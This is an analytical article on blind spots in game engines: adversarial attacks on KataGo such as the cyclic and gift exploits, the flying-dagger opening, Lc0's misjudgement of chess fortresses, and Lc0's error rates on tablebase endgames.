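Lan and colleagues count these games as wins for KataGo because players normally capture all the dead stones before applying the Tromp-Taylor rules. Wang and colleagues score them by the rules KataGo was trained on. They add in the later version of their paper that KataGo's training picks the rules at random for each game and gives them to the network as an input. The modified Tromp-Taylor rules were at least as common in training as any other combination, although Wu put their share at only a few percent, or 10%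 to 20% ignoring differences that don't matter here. KataGo also has optional settings for more human-like play, including one that encourages it to pass when the game seems over, but Wang and colleagues had turned these off.

One of their experiments supports both sides. They changed KataGo's code so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside territory that was provably its own. The adversary then lost all 1,600 games. So KataGo had been winning in the sense that matters to human players, and its only mistake was passing too soon. But a player who knows the scoring rule would capture the stones before passing, and KataGo's 99.5% win estimate was wrong under that rule.

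The fix lengthened games against the adversary from an average of 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a professional game, and a person would find it tiresome to play on when the result is clear. The attack is harder to copy than it looks. Simple programs that placed stones around the edge or mirrored KataGo's moves did much worse and won only as White, because of the compensation points for moving second. Wang and colleagues could reproduce the attack by hand only after turning on the setting that encourages passing. Tseng and colleagues later still used the restriction on passing when they trained adversaries against engines with fewer than 100 simulations, so that the adversaries wouldn't relearn this attack.

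### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found a different weakness in a KataGo network from December 2023. They took an early version of the cyclic adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic exploit, and trained it further against this network. The new adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games against KataGo with 512 simulations, and its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

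The trick depends on the rule against repeating an earlier board position. Consider three points in a row, with a white stone in the middle and the two outer points empty. KataGo, as White, plays on one outer point. Its two stones now have one liberty, the other outer point, and Black captures both by playing there. If White played in the middle again, it would capture Black's new stone, but this would restore the original position, with a lone white stone between two empty points, so the rule forbids it. The adversary arranges the rest of the board so that one of its dead groups comes back to life as a result.

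Some versions of the rule forbid repeating a position only if the same player is to move. They would allow White's recapture, because White was to move when the position first arose and Black would be to move after the recapture. KataGo trains on several sets of rules, but confusion between them probably doesn't explain the gift, since Tseng and colleagues point out that it wouldn't benefit KataGo even if the recapture were legal. The network also receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, but that input probably helps little when KataGo makes the gift, because the recapture becomes possible, and forbidden, only after Black has taken the stones.

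A human player can avoid the loss by not offering the stones, for example by playing on the other outer point and connecting the middle stone to safety. An amateur would not make this mistake, so it meets the usual test of a blind spot.

More search makes the attack much less effective, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above about 1,000 simulations. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, could carry out the attack by hand against KataGo without search, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 simulations. Tseng and colleagues think the attack depends on two conditions that conflict. KataGo has to rate the area highly enough to play there, but not search it enough to find what happens two or three moves later. KataGo plays elsewhere if there are better moves there, and otherwise it searches the adversary's local replies and finds the danger. In the cyclic exploit,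 the decisive mistake can come so many moves before the capture that even a large search may not reach the capture.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training. By May, the same adversary won none of 200 games at 512 simulations, so its true win rate was probably below 2%. Wu also found that older networks already misjudged these positions, even though the adversary rarely beat them, because it had learned to bring the positions about only against the network it trained on. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the May network from the same early starting point, so a variant of the gift attack might still work.

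### Most of the new attacks were still cyclic

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and most of the reliable attacks they found were new forms of the cyclic exploit. The gift attack was an exception. The first defence was KataGo's own training on cyclic positions. For the second, they started with a 2022 KataGo network and, in each of nine rounds, trained it to beat the latest adversary and then trained that adversary to beat the improved network. The third was a new engine with a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. The table gives the adversaries' win rates and the engine's simulations per move.

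| Engine | Attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, nearly always the same inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a large oblong loop | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, around a small group | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, with many stones in atari | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 |
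| After nine rounds | Cyclic, after several opening passes | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 |
| Transformer | Cyclic, on a crowded board | 78% at 65,536 |

All four attacks that still win often at 65,536 simulations are cyclic. This is good evidence that the cyclic weakness is unusually hard to remove, but weaker evidence that other serious weaknesses are rare. Five of the seven adversaries started from a program that could already carry out a cyclic attack, so further training was unlikely to lead them to a different kind. Of the two that started from the early version without this ability, one found the gift attack and the other found the cyclic attack that leaves many stones in atari.

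An adversary's starting point seems to matter a great deal. When Tseng and colleagues started one from KataGo's own weights, it made no visible progress in 50 million training steps. Training more adversaries from varied starting points would give a better idea of how many non-cyclic weaknesses exist.

### The flying dagger

Engines can also run into each other's blind spots by accident. In Yamashita's thread *CGOS source on github* (2021), members of a computer Go mailing list discussed why ratings were unreliable on a server where Go programs play each other. Wu said that one cause was the flying dagger, a corner opening sequence associated with the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. He called it by far the most complicated of the common corner sequences. Yamashita quoted the professional Hirofumi Ohashi's explanation that it combines ladders with capturing races, in which two groups each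 try to capture the other first.

Wu estimated that perhaps as many as 30% of games between some pairs of engines enter this sequence. It does harm only if one engine prefers the moves that lead to its own mistake and the other prefers the moves that allow and punish that mistake.

Suppose the path to the mistake has ten points where one of the engines could turn off. If the path consists of the engines' favourite moves, and they play their favourites 90% of the time, they reach the mistake in

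0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35% of games. Now suppose a different opponent plays one of the ten moves only 5% of the time. The share falls to about 2%. The first engine's blind spot is the same in both cases, but it costs many games against one opponent and almost none against the other.

Programmers often add randomness to an engine's opening moves so that it doesn't repeat the same game. According to Wu, this helps less than expected here. An engine may prefer one move so strongly that a reasonable amount of randomness rarely changes its choice, or only delays the sequence by a few moves. He suggested starting rating games from positions about 20 moves into human professional games, with each engine in a pair playing both sides.

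In a game against KataGo that Yamashita had found, Leela Zero made a serious mistake at move 34. Wu explained that it gave too little weight to KataGo's reply at move 35 and didn't see the follow-up at move 37, which looks like bad shape. By then, Leela Zero was already in a bad position. Judging by the programs' names, it ran 400 simulations a move and KataGo only 100. Wu said that Leela Zero's networks at the time consistently preferred the line leading to this mistake and then made it, so an opponent could win many games the same way.

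Wu counted at least five or six "enormous blind spots" in different variations of the flying dagger. Engines that learn only from self-play have trouble finding them because some rarely play the sequence, and others may learn only a few of its lines. KataGo had the same weakness in 2020. The sequence seldom came up in its self-play games, but an opponent could force it and would probably be winning by the end of the opening.

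The flying dagger is a recurring weakness that an opponent can prepare for, but it is also very hard for people. An amateur who hadn't studied it would probably go wrong too, so it is less like the cyclic exploit than the gift attack is. It is a blind spot mainly because an engine that otherwise plays far better than people can lose there to a prepared opponent.

### Miscounted liberties

Before Wang and colleagues published the cyclic exploit, Wu had described another weakness of networks that receive only the positions of the stones. These networks count the liberties of small groups well but have trouble with large groups, especially those with many branches.

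Counting a group's liberties is harder than adding up the empty points next to each stone, because stones can share a liberty. Black stones at D4, D5 and E4 have two, three and three empty neighbours, which adds up to eight. But E5 is next to both D5 and E4, so the group has only seven liberties. For a group that winds across the board, a convolutional network has to work out which stones are connected, find all the empty points next to them, and count each point once. This is harder because each layer combines information only from neighbouring points.

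Miscounting a group's liberties by one can decide a capturing race. Suppose Black and White each have a group with six liberties, none of them shared, and Black moves first. Black wins the race by one move. If White's group has seven liberties instead, White wins. An engine playing Black that misses one liberty of a large white group may therefore start a race it can't win.

Wu reported that when he gave the network liberty counts as an input, its errors from running short of liberties disappeared, as far as he could tell. He gave no figures, and no one seems to have published a systematic test. KataGo receives these counts, but Leela Zero doesn't, for the same reason it has no ladder inputs.

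In Yamashita's thread, Wu was more cautious about how much liberty counts help in large capturing races and in seki, where neither player can capture without losing their own stones. The number of liberties isn't always the number of moves needed for a capture. A player may need a preparatory move before safely filling a liberty, and liberties inside a large eye or shared by both groups count differently. Stones that no one can separate may also be several groups under the rules, each with its own liberty count. The network still has to combine these facts across the whole formation.

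These statements are compatible because the inputs correct errors in the plain count but don't determine who will win a complicated fight. KataGo already had these inputs when it lost to the cyclic exploit, so they don't prevent every mistake about a large group. Extra inputs can also have side effects. Wu found that a network with ladder inputs was less likely to search broken ladders, even in the rare positions where chasing one across the board wins something else.

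### Training from known problem positions

To address the flying dagger blind spot, Wu started some of KataGo's self-play training games from positions that he or other players had supplied, instead of from an empty board.

Starting games just after a neglected reply can break the cycle that keeps an engine from finding a good move, because the network gets direct evidence of how the reply turns out. As its value estimate for that position becomes more accurate, a search that tries the reply is more likely to return to it, and the policy can then learn to suggest it.

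In the 2021 discussion, Wu called this the main reason KataGo, once very vulnerable to the flying dagger, had come to play it fairly well. By then, KataGo often won games because its opponent fell into one of the traps. Tseng and colleagues report that about 14% of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches, and that this also improves its analysis of human games.

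Their transformer engine, trained without these positions, provides a small test. It played three games against professionals, running 65,536 simulations a move. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, chose the flying dagger in one game, gained a large early advantage when the engine misplayed it, and won. The engine won the other two, including a second game against Li in which he agreed to avoid the sequence. This fits Wu's account, but it is only one loss, and the engine was trained with about a sixtieth of the computation used for KataGo's December 2023 network.

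The same method has worked less well against the cyclic exploit. In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from cyclic positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the exploit. In 2024, he added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack. The cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 simulations then fell from 65% to 3%, but Tseng and colleagues soon trained another adversary that won 75% of its games. One likely reason is that the flying dagger starts from a fixed arrangement of stones in a corner, whereas cyclic groups can have many shapes and sizes, so a set of examples covers a much smaller share of the possible positions.

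Someone has to find a weakness before Wu can add it to KataGo's training. Players found the flying dagger in ordinary games, but finding the gift attack took as much computation as a single graphics processor does in about 1,700 days. In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues didn't test these because their modified version of the program couldn't run them.

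## Does Leela Chess Zero misjudge fortresses and locked positions?

Early versions of Lc0, like other engines, misjudged fortresses, positions where the side with more material can't make progress and the game is a draw. More recently, Lc0 has saved games against Stockfish by building fortresses while Stockfish's evaluation still showed it winning. Nobody seems to have measured how often Lc0's current networks misjudge such positions, so the evidence of improvement comes from a few striking games.

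### A draw behind a wall of pawns

In a locked position, blocked pawns leave few or no ways through. Many fortresses are locked, but some have an open board. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind study, includes a 1953 composition in which two knights hold out against a queen. The knights guard each other, and Black's king and queen can't get close enough to take away the white king's free squares in the corner. A locked position isn't always a fortress, because one side may be able to break through with a sacrifice.

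Friedel (2017), in *On human and computer intelligence in chess (with solution!)*, discusses a composed draw that a reader can check on a board. White has a king on e2, bishops on c2 and d8, and pawns on a2, b2, c3, d4, e5, f4, g4 and h3. Black has a king on b5, rooks on a6 and b7, a bishop on a5, and pawns on a3, b4, c5, d6, e7, f6, g5 and h4. If a rook is worth five pawns and a bishop three, Black is seven pawns ahead. White moves first and draws by giving up both bishops:

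1.Ba4+ Kxa4 2.b3+ Kb5 3.c4+ Kc6 4.d5+ Kd7 5.e6+ Kxd8 6.f5

If Black declines the first bishop and plays Kc4, White checks with Bb3+, the king has to return to b5, and White can repeat the checks forever. If Black takes the bishop, Black has only one legal reply to each of the next three pawn checks, partly because the bishop on d8 covers b6 and c7.

In the final position, each of the eight white pawns stands directly in front of a black pawn. Black's bishop can't attack the white pawns because they are all on light squares and it moves only on dark ones. Black's rooks can't attack them because Black's own pawns are in the way, and Black's king can't get past because the white pawns guard the light squares in front of them. White moves its king back and forth and ignores any piece that Black offers.

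Friedel reports that engines playing White chose a different first move and lost. He contrasts this with a position that the physicist Roger Penrose published in 2017, in which White has a king and four pawns against a queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns. Black's queen and rooks can't move because their own pieces and pawns box them in, and all three bishops are on dark squares, so White draws by keeping the king on light squares. Engines gave Black an advantage of 25 to 30 pawns but played White's moves perfectly. The wrong evaluation did no harm there because every sensible move draws, but such an error loses the game when the engine has to choose between a fortress and something else.

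### Why more search helps so little

A fully locked position is drawn once each side has made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so a search would have to go 100 single moves deep to reach the draw. By the earlier arithmetic for ladders, if the network gives its top move a prior of 50% at every step, a search reaches a depth of about 20 single moves with a million simulations and about 27 with 100 million.

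Threefold repetition also ends the game in a draw, but the side with more material can avoid it by moving a different piece. As long as the network gives the new positions a high value, the search chooses them over the repetition. Averaging the values of these positions doesn't correct the error either, because they all share the blocked pawns and extra rooks that cause it.

The error probably comes from self-play training. A player who is two rooks ahead wins almost every game, so an evaluation based largely on material is nearly always right. Fortresses are rare exceptions, so the network gets little training in evaluating them differently.

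To illustrate the effect of material, Zahavy and colleagues note that a web version of Stockfish correctly evaluated the Penrose position as a draw when Black had only one bishop but got it wrong when Black had two, although a second dark-squared bishop doesn't help Black. It was also right with one bishop and three extra black pawns, but wrong when a fourth was added. Material may not be the whole explanation, because an added bishop also gives Black more moves and makes the search harder to finish.

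The same error can stop an engine from building a fortress. In the composition with 1.Ba4+, the line to the locked position is only 11 single moves long and Black has few choices, so a search can easily reach the end. But White is then behind by the equivalent of 13 pawns instead of seven. Unless the network recognises the fortress, the engine rates this line below the moves that keep the bishops.

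### Evaluations that stay flat

In a message that Friedel published, Miguel Illescas, a grandmaster and computer scientist who worked on the chess computer Deep Blue, suggested a simple test for fortresses. Under his test, there is no win if several of the best moves have exactly the same evaluation and it stays stable. In 2012, Guid and Bratko based a detection method on a similar observation. When a position can be won, a deeper search usually finds some progress and the evaluation rises. In a fortress, the evaluation stays flat however deep the engine searches, even if it is as high as +5.

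Some locked positions have a flat evaluation for a long time even though one side can eventually break through. Leela Chess Zero's October 2018 post *Achilles heel of Chess engines* gives an example. White has a knight and seven pawns against seven pawns, and the pawns block each other. White wins by sacrificing the knight, but only at the right moment. Sacrificing it too early on g5 or b4 lets Black close the position for good, and in the solution given, the decisive sacrifice comes on move 19. An engine that took a flat evaluation as proof of a draw could miss this win.

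One of Friedel's readers, JoshuaVGreen, made this objection using a 1981 composition by Paul Lamford, in which White can win from behind what looks like an unbreakable wall. He argued that people would probably judge both the Illescas and Lamford positions to be draws, while engines would evaluate both as wins, so each would be right about one. He also suspected that false fortresses are much more common than real ones, in which case it is better for an engine to err by playing on. That is only a guess, but it shows why a test made up almost entirely of real fortresses can be misleading.

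Programmers have also had little reason to solve the problem, since evaluating a few rare positions better hardly affects an engine's results. An exception is Crystal, a version of Stockfish by Joseph Ellis that has code to detect fortresses and cuts off fewer branches of the search.

### The early Lc0 networks

Some players hoped that Lc0 would handle fortresses better than older engines because "Monte Carlo" tree search once meant playing out many random games from a position, and random games from a fortress would mostly end in draws. But Lc0 plays no random games, as the Leela Chess Zero post explains, and its network directs the search. According to the post, Lc0 was as bad at fortresses as other engines, and perhaps even more inclined to shuffle its pieces aimlessly in closed positions. The post includes two dozen positions for engines to solve, including the draw with 1.Ba4+, but no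 results, so it is a record of experienced users' impressions from Lc0's first year.

The writer also predicted that neural networks would eventually learn to recognise fortresses from more training games, whereas traditional engines would have to search 80 or more single moves ahead.

Hedinn Steingrimsson, a grandmaster, tested Lc0 more systematically in 2021. He collected known fortresses, made variations by adding or removing pieces, and gave them all to several Lc0 networks. According to Zahavy and colleagues, even the best network failed to solve all of them after a million simulations. In many cases, the search hadn't explored the right move enough. Results improved when he considered several of the engine's top moves instead of just the first and guided it through the stages of the solution. In other cases, Lc0 chose the right move but gave the position the wrong value.

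Steingrimsson concluded that Lc0 had trouble generalising to such positions. His variations test this well because an engine might evaluate a famous fortress correctly but misjudge the same fortress with one more bishop behind it. They may also be harder than the fortresses that arise in games, so the failures are better evidence that the weakness existed than of how often it worsened Lc0's results. The networks were also older convolutional ones, since the Chessprogramming wiki dates Lc0's adoption of transformers to 2022.

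### A team of AlphaZero players

Steingrimsson suggested that a group of engines with different skills might solve more fortresses than a single engine. Zahavy and colleagues tested this by training ten AlphaZero players that play differently from one another. The players share one network, and an extra input specifies which player the network should play as.

Player 0 trains only to win. Each of the others also gets a bonus for making its games differ from its teammates':

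bonus = (1 − (D / L)³) × φ · (ψ_own − ψ_nearest)

φ is a list of numbers that records where the pieces stand after a move. ψ_own is the average of these lists over the player's own games, and ψ_nearest is the average for the teammate whose games are most similar. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. D is the distance between ψ_own and ψ_nearest, and L is a target distance that the designers choose.

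When D is smaller than L, the player is rewarded for placing pieces on squares it uses more often than its nearest teammate does, so their styles drift apart. When D equals L, the bonus is zero and only winning is rewarded. When D exceeds L, the bonus changes sign and draws the styles back together. The ten players combined play as many training games as the single AlphaZero that Zahavy and colleagues compare them with.

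In a test, each player runs its own search, and a rule then picks one player. The main rule considers only the players whose values for the position are within a small margin of the highest, and picks the one with the lowest value. If three players give values of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20 and the margin is 0.05, the rule picks the player with 0.58. This is meant to avoid overestimates, because the highest of several guesses is often too high. Zahavy and colleagues also report how many positions at least one player solved, which is the most that any selection rule could achieve.

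This rule can help or hurt the evaluation of a fortress, depending on whose turn it is. Suppose half the players evaluate the position as a draw and the others evaluate it as a win for the stronger side. If the weaker side is to move, the players that evaluate it as a draw give the higher values and the rule picks one of them, but if the stronger side is to move, the mistaken players give the higher values and the rule usually picks one of those.

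### Fifty-three positions

The fortress test has 53 positions: two by Penrose with variations, 18 blocked positions that the researchers composed, and six fortress positions from Guid and Bratko and from Steingrimsson. After searching, the engine evaluates each position on a scale from 0 to 1, and its evaluation counts as correct if it is within 0.25 of the true result. For a draw, any value from 0.25 to 0.75 is correct.

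The table shows the percentage of correct evaluations. AlphaZero ran a million simulations in the short search and 100 million in the long search. The other engines had two minutes for the short search and 20 minutes for the long one.

| Engine | Short search | Long search |
|---|---|---|
| Single AlphaZero | 40.9 | 45.3 |
| Player 0 of the team | 40.9 | 50.3 |
| Team, with the rule choosing | 41.5 | 49.7 |
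| Team, if any player is right | 43.4 | 54.7 |
| Stockfish 8 | 30.4 | 32.2 |
| Stockfish 15 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Crystal | 54.5 | 58.5 |

With the long search, the single AlphaZero evaluates 24 positions correctly and the team about 26. Player 0 alone does as well as the team, so choosing between players adds nothing here. The gain must come from how player 0 trained, perhaps because it faced more varied opponents. Zahavy and colleagues trained each system only once at this size, so the two extra positions could easily be due to chance variation in training. At least one player is right on 29 positions, so the players succeed on different positions, but the rule for choosing between them often fails to pick the right one.

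With a hundred times as much search, the single AlphaZero gets only about two more positions right. Stockfish 15 gains more from ten times as much time, going from about 22 correct positions to 30. Crystal's special code helps most when time is short. Crystal leads Stockfish 15 by 12 percentage points after two minutes, but by only two points after 20 minutes.

Zahavy and colleagues don't give the baseline needed to interpret these scores. Their solutions list 46 of the 53 positions as draws, so a program that gave every position a value of 0.5 would score 87% and beat every engine in the table. The test shows that engines tend not to evaluate lopsided positions as draws, but it can't measure how well they distinguish a real fortress from a false one.

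The team did better on other material. On 200 hard puzzles from a computer chess forum, the single AlphaZero solved 66%, player 0 solved 68% and the team solved 78%. In games against the single AlphaZero from 74 openings, player 0 scored 54%. When Zahavy and colleagues chose the team's player for each opening by its results in other games from that opening, the team scored 57%, about 50 rating points better than its opponent. The team needs a separate search for each player, but the extra searching doesn't explain the whole advantage. On another set of puzzles, different players solved more between them than player 0 did in the same number of attempts.

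### Learning from the positions themselves

To find out why these positions are hard, Zahavy and colleagues also used a smaller AlphaZero, which trained in less than a day instead of a week. It evaluated only 3.6% of the positions correctly after a million simulations. They then started half of its training games from the test positions and another set of puzzles, without giving it the solutions, and it evaluated 96% correctly. The score rose to 100% when some of these games also started with the 50-move count well advanced, probably because the network saw more often how such games end.

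The AlphaZero design doesn't prevent a network from evaluating a fortress correctly, but the training has to include similar positions. To find out how similar, Zahavy and colleagues trained the program on 36 positions and tested it on the other 17. It got 15 right when they split the positions at random, so that variations of each theme appeared in both groups, but only two when they kept the best-known Penrose position and all its variations out of the training.

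The first result is weaker than it looks, because a program that always answered "draw" would also get about 15 right. The second is more revealing because 15 of the held-back positions are also draws. The program therefore hadn't learned to expect a draw behind an unfamiliar wall, even after training on 36 positions, most of them draws behind walls. KataGo's results were similarly uneven, since training on problem positions helped far more with the flying dagger than with the cyclic exploit.

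### Two fortresses against Stockfish

The evidence on Lc0's newer networks looks much more favorable. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a rapid game that Lc0 played against Stockfish in the 23rd Computer Chess Championship, using a transformer they had trained. Lc0 was in serious trouble but built a fortress and drew.

At one point, only the king move Kg7 held the draw. Monroe and Chalmers gave this position to a larger network with 243 million weights, and without any search it gave Kg7 a policy probability of 92.8%. It estimated a 2.2% chance of a win, 76.3% of a draw and 21.5% of a loss, which gives a value of about -0.19 on the scale from -1 to 1. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and evaluated the same position as +7 in its own favour, and its evaluation stayed above +3 for more than 100 moves. Monroe and Chalmers estimate that +3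 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%.

Another of their examples comes closer to a controlled test. In a different game against Stockfish, Lc0 trapped a white rook on b3 by pushing a pawn to b4. The large network gives this move its highest policy probability, 37%. Removing White's b2 pawn frees the rook, and the probability falls to 4.8%. The estimated chance of winning also falls, from 40% to 17%, although Black is now a pawn better off. The network's judgement therefore depends on whether the trap works, not only on material. Steingrimsson made the same kind of change to his fortresses, but here there is only one example.

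Grandmaster Luke McShane (2025) describes a more spectacular fortress in *Man and machine*, one of his chess columns for the *Spectator*. In an April 2025 game against Lc0, Stockfish, as White, was attacking Black's king and evaluated its position as practically a certain win. On move 47, Lc0 gave up its queen by capturing on f5, then closed the position so that White's queen and rooks could not get in. McShane writes that people can easily see this is a fortress. Stockfish moved its pieces around for more than 30 moves before sacrificing a rook, which McShane calls its only try. Captures restart the 50-move count, so the sacrifice also postponed the draw, which came after 132 moves.

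Lc0 found these draws without needing to search 100 moves ahead because its network could recognise the wall. But the two games show only that Lc0 did better than Stockfish, not that it did well. Stockfish won the April 2025 match, and *Chess AI* reports that it also did better than Lc0 on Plaskett's puzzle, a famous composed endgame.

In both games, Lc0 also faces the same task of building a fortress in a losing position. An engine can also fail to notice its opponent's fortress, or mistake a defence that can be broken for a fortress. These errors attract less attention because the game may end in a draw that looks ordinary. Monroe and Chalmers also helped build the networks they describe and chose examples that show them at their best, so even a large number of such examples can't give an error rate.

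### What the change to transformers explains

Transformers should plausibly be better at this, because whether a wall holds can depend on squares at opposite ends of the board, which a transformer can link directly. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chessformer* that distant squares affect each other less when the pawns are fixed. Their network, a later Lc0 design, therefore uses the whole position to calculate how strongly each square should draw on each of the others. A rook's square might have a strong link to the far end of its file in an open position and a weak one in a locked position.

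Monroe and colleagues report that the Chessformer design made Lc0 more than 100 rating points stronger, enough to score about 64% against the previous version. They also report that Lc0 then won major tournaments ahead of Stockfish. But fortresses decide few games, so a higher rating is weak evidence that Lc0 has learned to recognise them.

The training also changed along with the design. The 243-million-weight network trained on about 500 million games that an earlier transformer had played against itself. Zahavy and colleagues' results suggest how much training alone can matter. With a million simulations, their small AlphaZero evaluated about 4% of the fortress positions correctly and their full version 41%, although both had the same design. Czech, Blüml, Steingrimsson and colleagues argue in *Representation Matters for Mastering Chess* that better input features improve AlphaZero more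 than switching to a transformer does. To find out how much the transformer helps with fortresses, someone would have to train both kinds of network on the same games and give them the same test.

Nobody seems to have repeated Steingrimsson's test on Lc0's current networks. Doing so wouldn't be hard, since Zahavy and colleagues have published all 53 of their positions. A fair version would add a similar number of locked positions that one side can break open, such as the one with the knight sacrifice on move 19, so that an engine couldn't do well by evaluating every position as a draw.

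Games against people don't settle whether Lc0 misjudges locked positions either. Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka in 2008 by closing the position and offering sacrifices until it pushed too hard for a win, and he later used similar tactics to draw with a chess bot called Mittens. Neither opponent was Lc0, and there seems to be no well-documented game in which a person drew against a current Lc0 network by locking the board. In 2025, Nakamura lost a series of blitz games 14–2 to a version of Lc0 tuned to start without one of its knights.

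## What do solved endgames and composed puzzles reveal?

The evidence on fortresses consists mostly of examples, because nobody can list every fortress. For endgames with few pieces, however, a tablebase covers every legal position, so researchers can test an engine on all of them and count its mistakes. The resulting error rate doesn't depend on which examples someone chose, or on a judge that may share the engine's faults. Composed puzzles and single games can't give an error rate, but they can show in detail how a search misses a move.

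### Twenty million endgame positions

In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Lc0 on nine endings with three or four pieces, counting the kings. They left out positions where every legal move has the same result, since an engine can't make a mistake there. In each remaining position, Lc0 chose one move, which counted as a mistake if it threw away a win or turned a draw into a loss.

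They compared two networks from the same training run. The weak one had been updated only 60 times since random play, while the strong one was the best version up to May 2021. Each network played first by policy alone, choosing the move with the highest probability, and then with a search of 400 simulations. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, 2021), a thesis that extends the paper, adds mistake counts for 1,600 simulations. The table shows the number of mistakes in seven of the endings, with the kings omitted from each ending's name.

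| Ending | Positions | Weak, policy | Weak, 400 | Strong, policy | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn v nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Queen v queen | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| Queen v rook | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Rook v rook | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn v pawn | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
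| Pawn v queen | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| Pawn v rook | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

The strong network made no mistakes with a queen or rook against a bare king, even without search. Its policy was wrong in 0.23% of positions across all six four-piece endings. With 1,600 simulations, it made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions, or about one in 230,000.

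Training mattered more than search in this test. The weak network with 1,600 simulations made about 80,000 mistakes in the four-piece endings, compared with about 48,000 for the strong network without search. Extra search also helped the strong network more. Going from 400 to 1,600 simulations cut its mistakes to an eighth but only halved the weak network's.

Haque and colleagues also sorted the positions by the number of moves to mate. The strong network's policy did worst at distances that were rare among the positions, even when mate was only a few moves away. The researchers give no firm explanation for this and did not count how often such positions came up in Lc0's training games. With 400 simulations, nearly all the remaining mistakes were in positions where mate was many moves away.

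Most of the endings were easier to draw than to win, but queen against rook was an exception. The strong policy was wrong in 2% of the drawn positions there and only 0.15% of the won ones. Draws are rare in this ending because the queen nearly always wins. The counts in the table are more reliable than the paper's separate error rates. One of those rates, 0.41% for won positions with pawn against rook at 400 simulations, can't be right because there were only 196 mistakes in 5.5 million positions.

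These rates can't be converted into mistakes per game because a tablebase gives equal weight to every arrangement of the pieces, including many that no sensible game would reach. Lc0 can also look up these endings in tablebases during play, in which case it doesn't need to work them out.

### A harder ending with five pieces

Haque then tested the strong network on queen and rook against queen, using a random 1% of the positions. Removing those where no mistake was possible left 830,716 positions.

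| Simulations | Mistakes in won positions | Mistakes in drawn positions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 1.14% | 5.19% | 1.86% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

At 1,600 simulations, the error rate in this five-piece ending is about 65 times the average for four-piece endings. The engine still got about 230 positions in the sample wrong, which suggests about 23,000 errors in the whole ending. Haque chose this ending partly because it contains long, difficult wins, so the fifth piece may not explain the whole increase.

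Haque's figures don't support the strong claim in *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) that some five-piece endings are far beyond even the strongest network with deep search. Lc0 chose a correct move in all but one of about 3,600 positions, and in the hardest case that Haque followed to the end, it found a winning move after 80,187 simulations. It also immediately chose the right first move in the ending's longest win, which takes 131 single moves. Some positions remained unsolved at the search budgets tested, but nobody has shown that a larger search can't solve them.

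### When search replaces the right move

Search usually corrects the policy's mistakes, but it sometimes replaces a correct move with a wrong one. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the policy alone chose a correct move but the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations all chose a wrong one. These positions account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations.

One of them is a race between two pawns. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7, and White is to move. White wins by pushing the pawn at once:

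1.d4 g5 2.d5 g4 3.d6 g3 4.d7 g2 5.d8=Q g1=Q 6.Qd3+ Kc1 7.Qc3+ Kd1 8.Qa1+

Black's king now has to leave the bottom row, and White's queen takes Black's queen on g1. If the king goes to the corner on move 6 or to b1 on move 7, White soon mates with the queen on b2. If White starts with 1.Kb3 instead, Black gets a queen first and the game is drawn.

The network gives the winning move, 1.d4, a prior of 35.6% and 1.Kb3 a prior of 34.8%. It rates the positions after both moves as close to a draw, with values between 0.10 and 0.15 on a scale from -1 to 1. Along the winning line, the values stay low until 8.Qa1+, the fifteenth move counting both sides, after which they exceed 0.99. With 1,600 simulations, Lc0 plays 1.Kb3. At about 2,200, the search reaches enough of the high-value positions for the average value of 1.d4 to jump, and from 2,700 Lc0 plays 1.d4.

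The average is slow to rise because it includes many continuations that White would never choose. Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a winning move has received 800 simulations. Of these, 780 ended in positions that the network values at 0.05, and 20 got far enough along the one winning line to return 0.99. The average is

(780 × 0.05 + 20 × 0.99) / 800 ≈ 0.07

If a drawing move has an average of 0.12, it still looks better than the winning move. Under best play, the winning move is worth 1, because White can choose the winning line every time and Black can't avoid it. The winning move's average passes 0.12 only after about 63 simulations have returned 0.99. After that, the error soon disappears.

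The prior can't prevent this, because its bonus fades and a long search depends almost entirely on the values. If the values are wrong everywhere the search can reach, the prior's first choice loses its advantage even when it is correct.

However, the policy sometimes preferred its first choice only slightly. In the pawn race, it favored the right move by less than one percentage point. In a queen ending where the search chose the wrong move with 400 simulations and the right one with 800, the policy's prior was 7.3% for the right move and 7.0% for the wrong one. Some of these cases are near-ties in which the right move happened to rank first.

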